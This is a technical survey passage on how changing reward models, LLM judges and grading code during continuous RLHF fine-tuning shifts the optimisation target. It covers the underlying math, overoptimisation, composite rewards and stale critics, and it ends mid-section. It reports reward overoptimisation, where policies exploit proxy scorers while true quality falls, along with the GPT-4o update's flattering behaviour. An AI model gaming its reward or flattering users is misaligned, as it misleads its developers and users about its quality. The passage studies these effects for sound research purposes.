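# Reward-Model Changes in Continuous Fine-Tuning: Shifting Targets, Measurement and Version Control

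## How a continuous fine-tuning loop uses a scoring model

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. In one common form, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer grades them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make well-graded answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and a saved copy of it is called a checkpoint. When the grades derive from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

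Developers repeat this process many times on the same line of models. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, depicts modern post-training (all training after a model's first pass through web text) as many rounds of generating new responses, scoring them and updating the model. The lecture also reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, partly estimates, in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026. The scorer rarely stays the same over so many rounds. Developers retrain it on new data, replace it with a stronger one or revise its instructions, and each change alters both what the training rewards and the scale used to measure progress.

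### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop starts with prompts, which may come from users, paid annotators or other language models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues combined 137,000 prompts from an existing dataset of human conversations with 369,000 written by a large language model.

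The policy then answers each prompt, often several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The scorer takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. A pipeline can change that number before the optimiser receives it, by weighting several scorers against each other, filtering out some responses and normalising the scores of the rest. The reward signal is the number the optimiser receives.

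The next step is to update the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, does this in many small steps, drawing new responses from the updated policy each time. Rejection sampling is a cruder method. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes a version in which the policy generates a batch of responses to each prompt, the scorer picks the best one, and ordinary supervised training teaches the policy to reproduce the picks.

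After enough training steps, the developers evaluate the checkpoint, ideally with tests or people that had no part in the training reward. They deploy it if the results are satisfactory. Users' conversations, corrections and choices between paired responses then become new data, which the developers use to build a new scorer or revise the old one for the next round of the loop. A scorer version is one exact state of everything that determines the reward signal: the model weights, judge prompt, rubric and grading code, plus the weighting, filtering and normalisation applied to the resulting scores.

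### Reward models, judges and grading code

Scorers come in three kinds, and pipelines can mix them.

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model, trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The Llama 2 team built theirs from a chat checkpoint, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. This gave the reward model the same pretrained knowledge as the policy, because the team reasoned that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour invented facts. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and both often disagreed with the annotators. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the annotators' choice 63.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators had marked one response as significantly better, but 54.7%, slightly above chance, when they had judged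 the two nearly equal.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt or rubric that tells it how to grade. It needs no separate preference training, and a developer can change it by editing a sentence in the prompt or rubric. Some judges rate a response alone, while others compare it with alternatives. *RRC* (2026) describes a reward for which the judge compares a new response with several reference responses. The reward is proportional to the number of references that the new response beats.

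Grading programs suit tasks with checkable answers. The program runs the policy's code against tests or compares a final answer with the known solution. Lambert lists training on such "verifiable rewards" as one of the three main optimisation methods in post-training, along with supervised fine-tuning and preference fine-tuning. Adding a test case or making the answer parser more lenient creates a new scorer version, even though code seems the most stable of the three kinds of scorer.

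### The Bradley-Terry loss

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to give either a consistent mark. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built their method on this observation, asking people to compare video clips of simulated robots and Atari games one or two seconds long. To turn choices into numbers they used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as the prevalent approach. The model gives every response a hidden score and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

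$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model whose adjustable weights are $\phi$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training searches for the weights that make the recorded human choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

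$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response the annotator chose, $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model assigns that choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss for the pair is 0.13. If the chosen response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

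The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. A raw score of 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a raw score of 3 from its successor until someone aligns the two scales.

### The KL-penalised objective

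With a scorer in hand, the developers train the policy to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, a probability distribution over responses to the prompt $x$, and $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The first term is the average reward, and the second is the KL penalty, with strength $\beta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the checkpoint from which training began, and grows as the policy comes to favour responses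 that the reference model would rarely produce.

For a given scorer the objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. (Some papers write beta for the reciprocal, so that a large beta there means a weak penalty.)

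How much the penalty contributes in practice is unclear. Bai and colleagues set its strength to 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it acted much like stopping the training early, though they warned that this result could depend heavily on their settings. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the scoring model's errors.

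### Overoptimisation, and why developers refresh scorers

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher score still means a better response. Gao and colleagues gave it its standard measurement. Human labels were too expensive for the number of readings they wanted, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and from those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and watched both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

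$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores and a gentler decline.

Bai and colleagues saw the same divergence with human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the model used for training gave higher scores. The test probably understates the problem, since two models trained on similar data can make the same errors.

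Much of the problem is that the reward model was trained on responses from an earlier policy. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it no longer helps. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the initial model's responses are mostly of low value, which leaves the reward model poorly calibrated for the high-value responses that training moves the policy toward. Collecting more labels on the old responses does not fix this, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains formally. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the responses it was trained on, and that approximation is generally the wrong one for a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data from the original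 policy.

A recent refinement puts a number on how little extra data can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain in true quality is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may spend, $M$ the number of comparisons, $s$ the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. The logarithm grows slowly: with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts the data ceiling by only about 40%. In experiments over that same range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gain followed the square root of $\log M$ closely ($R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, against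 0.571 for a straight line in $M$), although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well there. All the comparisons came from one fixed reference policy. The law thus describes the return on more data of the old kind, and the paper leaves adaptive collection, where each policy generates the next batch, to future work.

Adaptive collection is what continuous loops rely on. Iterated RLHF means repeated rounds of collecting preferences on the latest policy, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts for it. Divide a journey of length $d$ into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, with a new reward model for each, and the sum of the rounds is

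$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Refreshing the scorer over $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. The first few refreshes raise the score most, since going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. This prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The paper reports no test of either assumption over several rounds.

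### Three changes that share the name drift

Practitioners often call any unexplained movement in a training loop drift, and the word covers three separate events.

Suppose a customer-support model's answers are being received less well because of their length. The policy may have learned to write longer answers while the scorer stayed the same. This is distribution shift, a change in the responses that the scorer has to grade. Alternatively, the developers may have installed a new scorer that favours brevity, so answers that used to score well now score poorly. This is target shift, a change in which responses the reward signal favours, and it can happen overnight without any change to the policy. The customers could also have changed. If they now read on their phones and want three lines instead of a page, the policy and the scorer can both be out of date even though neither has changed.

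The three events affect one another. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) stresses that in an iterated loop the current policy generates the training data for the next reward model, so distribution shift in one round helps shape the target shift that follows. With a comparative judge, this feedback can happen much faster. *RRC* points out that if the judge's reference responses come from the current policy, the reward for an identical answer changes with every policy update, even though the judge itself has not changed. Drawing the reference responses from a fixed model removes the effect. The scorer version therefore includes those responses as well as the judge's prompt.

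Changes in people's preferences are the hardest of the three to detect from inside the loop, because the Bradley-Terry loss assumes that all the labels come from a single scoring rule. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online RLHF with a dataset that only grows, so each new reward model trains on every comparison from the first round on. If tastes or annotation guidelines change between rounds, the reward model averages the old standard with the new one.

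### Non-stationary rewards

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a stationary reward function, meaning that the same response to the same prompt earns the same reward on average throughout training. Kaufmann and colleagues state that RLHF violates this assumption whenever it updates the reward model. In its notation for iterated RLHF, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) writes the reward model of round $t$ as $r_t$. The policy of that round maximises $r_t$ alone, so each round solves a different problem.

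Christiano and colleagues faced this problem early. Their system ran three processes in parallel: the policy trained, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model was retrained on all the comparisons so far, with its new weights sent back to the policy. Because the reward function "may be non-stationary", they chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards of recent behaviour. Methods that rely on stored estimates of future reward need more correction when the reward model changes. The team also had to adjust the exploration setting in their robotics experiments, since a changing reward could otherwise leave the policy exploring too little.

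They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning and adding none later. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. A changing reward model was less of a problem than a fixed one, and later work has mostly supported this. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, various teams have applied conventional algorithms to changing reward models with little or no modification, and others have made value-based methods work by rescoring stored experience after each reward-model update.

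### Update schedules since 2017

Early language-model pipelines worked in roughly weekly rounds. In each round, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and policies. They trained each policy afresh instead of continuing from the previous one. Since RLHF tends to narrow the variety of a policy's responses, they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data diverse. As the responses improved, the comparisons became harder for the reward model to judge. The final reward model reached 74% accuracy on comparisons from the earliest models but 67% on those from the iterated policies. Crowdworkers still preferred the policy trained with iterated data, even when the total number of comparisons was held equal.

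Meta's annotators also delivered comparisons in weekly batches, and the Llama 2 team trained five successive versions of its chat model. The team thought it important to collect preferences on the latest model before each new round, because reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". The third version became worse at rhyming after training only on samples from the version before it, and the team responded by bringing back top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds. Other things change between rounds besides the reward model, so a new reward model is not necessarily the cause of a lost skill.

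*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a periodic scheme that retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting weights after every 400 batches of comparisons. Retraining more often gives a larger improvement over a single round, but requires more complete training runs. The paper's own algorithm avoids these repeated runs by updating both models incrementally as comparisons arrive. Each update to the reward model creates a new version, so this approach produces many versions instead of a handful of dated ones.

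Deployment has also sped up. In March 2026, the code-editor company Cursor reported producing a new checkpoint of its Composer model every five hours, trained on signals from users' interactions. At that pace, a team can train dozens of checkpoints with one scorer version, or change the scorer between any two checkpoints.

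## How a new scorer changes what is being optimised

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so comparing the solutions for two scorer versions shows how the new scorer changes the training target. Some scorer changes raise every score without changing the target, while others lead to a different policy even though the average score barely moves.

### The best policy for a given scorer

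Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two terms merge into a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The quantities in the denominator do not sum to one, but dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

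$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which makes the KL divergence zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation, then inverts the formula to train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model.

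Now suppose the developers replace the scorer $r$ with a new version $r'$. Dividing the new optimum by the old one gives

$$\frac{\pi'^*(y)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{Z}{Z'}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r'(y)-r(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The reference model cancels out, leaving only the change in each response's score, divided by $\beta$, and a rescaling that is the same for every response. The new optimum is therefore the policy that would result from fine-tuning the old optimum with itself as the reference model and the change in score as the reward. A response can lose probability even if its score rises, when the scores of other responses rise by more.

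### Offset, scale and order

A small example shows the three ways scores can change. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let $\beta$ be 1 and the old scores be 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each reference probability by $e$ to the power of the response's score gives weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their total of 2.79 gives the optimum in the first row of the table. The last column shows the old optimum's average score under each scorer version.

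| Scorer version | Scores for A, B, C | Best policy for A, B, C | Average score of the old optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0, 1, 2 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 |
| Old plus 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 6.35 |
| Old doubled | 0, 2, 4 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 2.70 |
| B and C swapped | 0, 2, 1 | 0.15, 0.68, 0.17 | 1.11 |

Adding 5 to every reward multiplies each response's weight, and the sum of the weights, by $e^5$, so the optimal policy does not change. The same holds if the constant differs between prompts, because the policy only distributes probability among responses to a given prompt.

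Doubling the scores keeps the ranking but makes the policy favour higher-scoring responses more strongly. In the example, the KL divergence between the optimum and the reference model rises from 0.32 to 0.92. Multiplying every score by $a$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. A new reward model that ranks responses the same way as the old one, but spaces their scores twice as far apart, therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$, even if nobody edits the configuration. Doubling $\beta$ would restore the old target.

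Swapping the scores of B and C changes the target. B's weight rises by a factor of $e$ and C's falls by the same factor, so the odds of B against C go from 0.55 to 4.1. A's probability falls from 0.18 to 0.15, although its score has not changed, because the total weight of the other responses has grown. The old policy's average score falls by only 0.24, the smallest shift of the three changes, even though the target moves the most. The jump in average reward on the day of a switch is therefore a poor guide to how much the target has changed. Changes to an LLM judge can be grouped in a similar way, by whether they affect the zero point of its scale, the order of responses or the resolution of its grades.

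All this assumes that the reference model stays the same when the scorer changes. Iterated pipelines sometimes reset it, too. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested one set-up that penalises the policy for moving away from the model with which the current round began. If each round reached its optimum and the next round used that optimum as its reference, the exponents would add up:

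$$\pi_2^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)+r'(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With the old scores in round one and the swapped scores in round two, the resulting probabilities are 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38. C's probability is more than twice what it would be under a fixed reference, because the reference model still reflects the old scorer's high score for C.

### How closely training follows the formula

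Real training runs use values of $\beta$ much smaller than 1. Wolf and colleagues use 0.0001, so a score difference of 0.001 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, in its account of the same theorem, that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference model can produce. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, more than 99.9% of the probability in the example would be on C under the old scores and on B under the swapped scores. When the penalty is weak, a small reversal at the top of the ranking is enough to move nearly all of the target's probability.

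PPO approaches this optimum in small steps rather than computing it by listing every possible response, and developers usually stop training long before reaching it. The formula therefore gives the direction in which a new scorer moves the model, but how far the model moves depends on the length of the run.

A new scorer can move the optimum a long way while barely changing the policy that training produces. Suppose that it gives 2 extra points to a response that the reference model produces once in a million attempts. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum shifts almost entirely to that response, but a training run will barely move towards it because it almost never samples it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If two reward functions differ only on responses that are sufficiently improbable at the start, the policies trained on them stay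 close together for a given length of training, even when the optimiser uses exact gradients rather than samples. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and no KL penalty, and the longer the run, the rarer those responses have to be. When a team compares two scorer versions, the first disagreements to matter are therefore those over responses that the current policy already gives.

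A larger score scale can also reduce the variety of the policy's responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that only mark responses as valid or invalid. Ideally, the policy would drop the invalid responses and keep the reference model's relative probabilities among the valid ones. When the network can't represent that distribution exactly, a small $\beta$ pushes it toward an ever smaller set of valid responses. The paper describes this as a qualitative prediction. Since doubling the scores is equivalent to halving $\beta$, a scorer with wider gaps between its scores could have the same effect.

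Some algorithms cancel part of the change before it reaches the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is popular for training reasoning models, draws several responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For a group containing A, B and C once each, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under the old scores, and they stay the same if 5 is added to every score or every score is doubled. Under the swapped scores they become −1.22, 1.22 and 0. In groups of only two responses, the advantages depend only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. With this normalisation, the exponential formula no longer describes the final policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies at which GRPO settles and show that they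 combine the reward with the reference model in a fundamentally different way. The effect of rescaling the scores therefore depends on the algorithm, but changing their order affects the policy under both.

### Why two reward models share no zero point

The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding any function of the prompt, $C(x)$, to a reward model $r(x,y)$ therefore gives an equivalent model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all these equivalents imply the same human choices and lead to the same best policy. Preference data cannot distinguish between them, so two training runs can settle on different versions of $C$ by accident.

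The offset between two reward models can vary from prompt to prompt, which is worse than a single unknown offset. Suppose two reward models agree on every comparison between responses to the same prompt, but the newer one scores responses 3 points higher on coding prompts and 3 points lower on medical ones. Their average scores match on an even mix of coding and medical prompts. If the share of coding prompts then rises to three quarters, the newer model's average rises by 1.5 points relative to the older one's, although neither the policy nor either reward model has changed. Subtracting each model's overall mean from its scores therefore aligns the two models only on the mix of prompts used to measure those means.

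Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into this problem when combining several reward models by taking the median or the lowest score. Neither statistic is meaningful if each model has its own zero for each prompt. They added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in every comparison toward zero, which removes most of the freedom to shift a prompt's scores. Another remedy is to subtract $\beta\log Z(x)$ from each score. Rafailov and colleagues show that this selects exactly one reward model from each family of equivalent ones. In the three-response example, it turns both 0, 1, 2 and 5, 6, 7 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. For a real language model, though, $Z$ is a sum over every possible response and takes a lot of computation to estimate. Score differences between two responses to the same prompt need no correction.

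The data constrain the scale of the scores more than their zero point, because the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. But if annotators always agree on which response is better, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the scale depends on when training stops. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons for different lengths of time can therefore rank responses the same way but score them on different scales.

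### Composite rewards

Many pipelines add several scores together, each with its own weight:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

A reward component can influence the policy only if it scores responses to the same prompt differently. If every response passes the format check, the format reward has no influence, whatever its weight. A component's effective weight is $w_i\sigma_i$, where $w_i$ is its nominal weight and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its scores across the responses to a prompt.

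Suppose a reward gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and conciseness a weight of 0.2. Correctness is either 0 or 1, and half the responses are correct, so its spread is 0.5. Conciseness runs from 0 to 10 with a spread of 3. Multiplying each weight by its spread gives effective weights of 0.4 for correctness and 0.6 for conciseness, and a correct answer loses to a wrong one that is 5 points more concise. If a developer later rescales the conciseness score to run from 0 to 1, its effective weight drops to 0.06 and correctness rises from 40% to 87% of the combined effective weight, even though the file that lists the weights has not changed.

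Adding a component weakens the others in a similar way. Suppose two unrelated components each have an effective weight of 1. The total then has a spread of $\sqrt{2}$, and each component has a correlation of 0.71 with it. A third unrelated component with an effective weight of 3 raises the total spread to $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.32. The correlation of the first two with the total falls to 0.30, while the newcomer's is 0.90. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the general rule for GRPO with large groups. Once each $r_i$ includes its weight, its correlation with the advantage is

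$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the total.

How a new component weakens the older ones depends on the algorithm. In the exponential formula with a fixed $\beta$, the new component adds its own factor and leaves the others unchanged. Two responses that tie on the new component therefore keep their previous odds, and the new component overrides the older ones only where it favours a different response and outweighs them. GRPO also shrinks the older components in absolute terms, because it divides everything by the larger spread of the total reward. A one-point lead on an old component used to produce a 0.71 difference in advantage and now produces a difference of 0.30, even between responses that tie on the new component. OpenAI cited a weakening of this general kind as part of its explanation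 for the flattering behaviour of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Ichihara and colleagues found a severe case of this imbalance when they trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score had the larger spread in the training run they plotted. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it wrote a simple English paraphrase instead of Japanese. An LLM judge not used in training preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, but two other models trained in the same way won 66% and 53% of their comparisons.

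A component's effective weight depends on the policy, because the spread of its scores depends on the responses. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on a seven-part reward that included 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. Before training, programs from the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, ran without errors 61% of the time and passed every test 1.75% of the time. If those rates held for every problem, the effective weights would be about 0.12 for running and 0.08 for passing, the reverse of the nominal order. Programs from the 7-billion-parameter model ran without errors 81% of the time and passed every test 15% of the time, which on the same assumption would give effective weights of about 0.10 and 0.21. The real figures will differ because some problems are harder than others, but the effective weights under the same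 reward clearly differ between a weak policy and a strong one.

One way to deal with unequal spreads is to normalise each component separately before adding them, as Ichihara and colleagues and *GDPO* (2026) do. In the translation experiment, this kept the Llama model's accuracy at 0.66 and raised its win rate to 68.8%. It also means that training is unaffected when a new version of one component differs from the old only in offset or scale. But it gives every component a similar influence, including one whose small differences are mostly noise. Hu and colleagues object that a single reward can almost entirely determine the number by which GRPO divides the others. In their worked example, one of three rewards supplies 91.1% of the variance of the total. They replace that number with one that depends only on how strongly the rewards correlate, and they leave the designer's relative weights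 unchanged.

On four coding benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% after training with GRPO, 48.9% with *GDPO*'s method and 51.5% with the researchers' own method. All three methods used the same seven scores and nominal weights, and differed only in normalisation.

### Similar accuracy, different targets

Developers usually judge a new reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which says little about which policy the model will produce.

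Changing only the random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, can change which output a reward model scores highest. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times into a reward model, again with different seeds. At the largest of three sizes, 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models for summarising Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so an ordinary acceptance test would not have distinguished them. Yet when two of them scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summary matched only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% if they shared one. With 64 summaries, agreement fell to 26% and 43%.

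Because of this disagreement, part of a measured improvement may not be real. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 on the reward model used to pick them. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the same summaries an average of 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to one pretraining seed. Reinforcement learning widened the gap, especially when the KL penalty was weak, because it moved the policy toward responses that the preference data barely covered.

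The differences also showed in the trained policies' behaviour. In a chatbot experiment with five reward models from different pretraining runs, the policies trained on three of them wrote about half of their answers as lists. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Retraining a reward model on identical data with a new seed can thus shift the target. The policy trained on the average of the five models also wrote lists about half the time.

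These were small models by today's standards, but later work has reached the same conclusion with other methods. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses and put their scores on a common scale. Three of them had almost the same accuracy on a standard dataset, between 75.4% and 76.2%. On the policy's own responses, their accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 64.0%, and the variance of their scores from 0.31 to 0.56. Variance matters because a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses gives the policy little to learn from, however well it ranks them. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts, measured across the five models, the true reward, and a sixth model that ranked responses perfectly but with compressed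 gaps between their scores. Accuracy on the standard dataset had a correlation of −0.51, though the deliberately compressed model helps to explain the negative sign.

Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models on several policies and found that the best choice depended on the policy. The least accurate model's own score rose the most on every policy, without a matching rise in true quality. A scorer that suited one checkpoint may therefore suit the next less well, and a steep rise in reward after a switch is not evidence that the new scorer is better.

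The optimisation target can change even when the preference labels stay the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model during the run without collecting new comparisons. It weights each old comparison by the probability that the current policy would write the two responses, divided by the probability that the original policy would. Comparisons between responses typical of the current policy then count for more. Training on the reweighted data generally produces a different reward model with a different best policy. In tests on summarisation and chatbot tasks, the resulting policies were better than those from standard RLHF.

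Some of these differences should be predictable before training. Shang and colleagues built variants of accuracy that weight each wrong ranking by how much it would harm the policy being trained. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these variants typically correlated with training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

Measuring the effect of a new target takes more than one training run, because training is itself random. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies on two reward objectives, with three seeds each, and compared them on a behavioural measure called the dependence gap. One objective gave values of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the other gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The spread between runs with the same reward was larger than the difference between the rewards. A team that switches scorers and trains only once could easily mistake variation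 between seeds for an effect of the switch.

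## What the switch disturbs inside a training run

A reward-model change can disrupt a run in progress even when the target stays the same. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the best policy, but the run keeps many numbers derived from earlier scores, such as predictions of future reward, running averages, stored rewards and cut-offs. These stay on the old scale until something updates them.

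### The critic

PPO usually trains a value network, or critic, alongside the policy. For each partial response, the critic predicts the score the finished response will receive. The algorithm compares this prediction with the outcome to compute each token's advantage, which is positive if the outcome was better than predicted. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the reward model stays fixed while training refits the critic after every batch. Changing the reward model immediately makes the critic's predictions out of date.

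Whether this biases the policy update depends on how the algorithm uses the predictions. In the simplest case the critic only supplies a baseline $b(s)$, which the algorithm subtracts from the final score. Here $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and $p_a$ is the probability that the policy gives to $a$ as the next token. Since $p_a\nabla_\theta\log p_a$ equals $\nabla_\theta p_a$, the baseline's contribution to the expected gradient is

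$$\sum_a p_a\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_a = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a p_a = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The derivation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the baseline $b$ does not depend on the action $a$, so the result holds however stale the baseline is.

A stale baseline adds noise to the policy gradient. Suppose the policy gives a good response and a bad one with equal probability, the old reward model scores them 1 and 0, and the critic predicts 0.5. Every sample, good or bad, then contributes 0.25 to the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the good response. If a new reward model adds 5 to both scores while the critic still predicts 0.5, a good sample contributes 2.75 and a bad one −2.25. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 2.5, so it takes a batch of 100 samples to reduce the noise in the average to the size of the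 signal.

Many PPO runs go further and use the critic's later predictions in place of part of the real outcome, which is called bootstrapping. The usual formula comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

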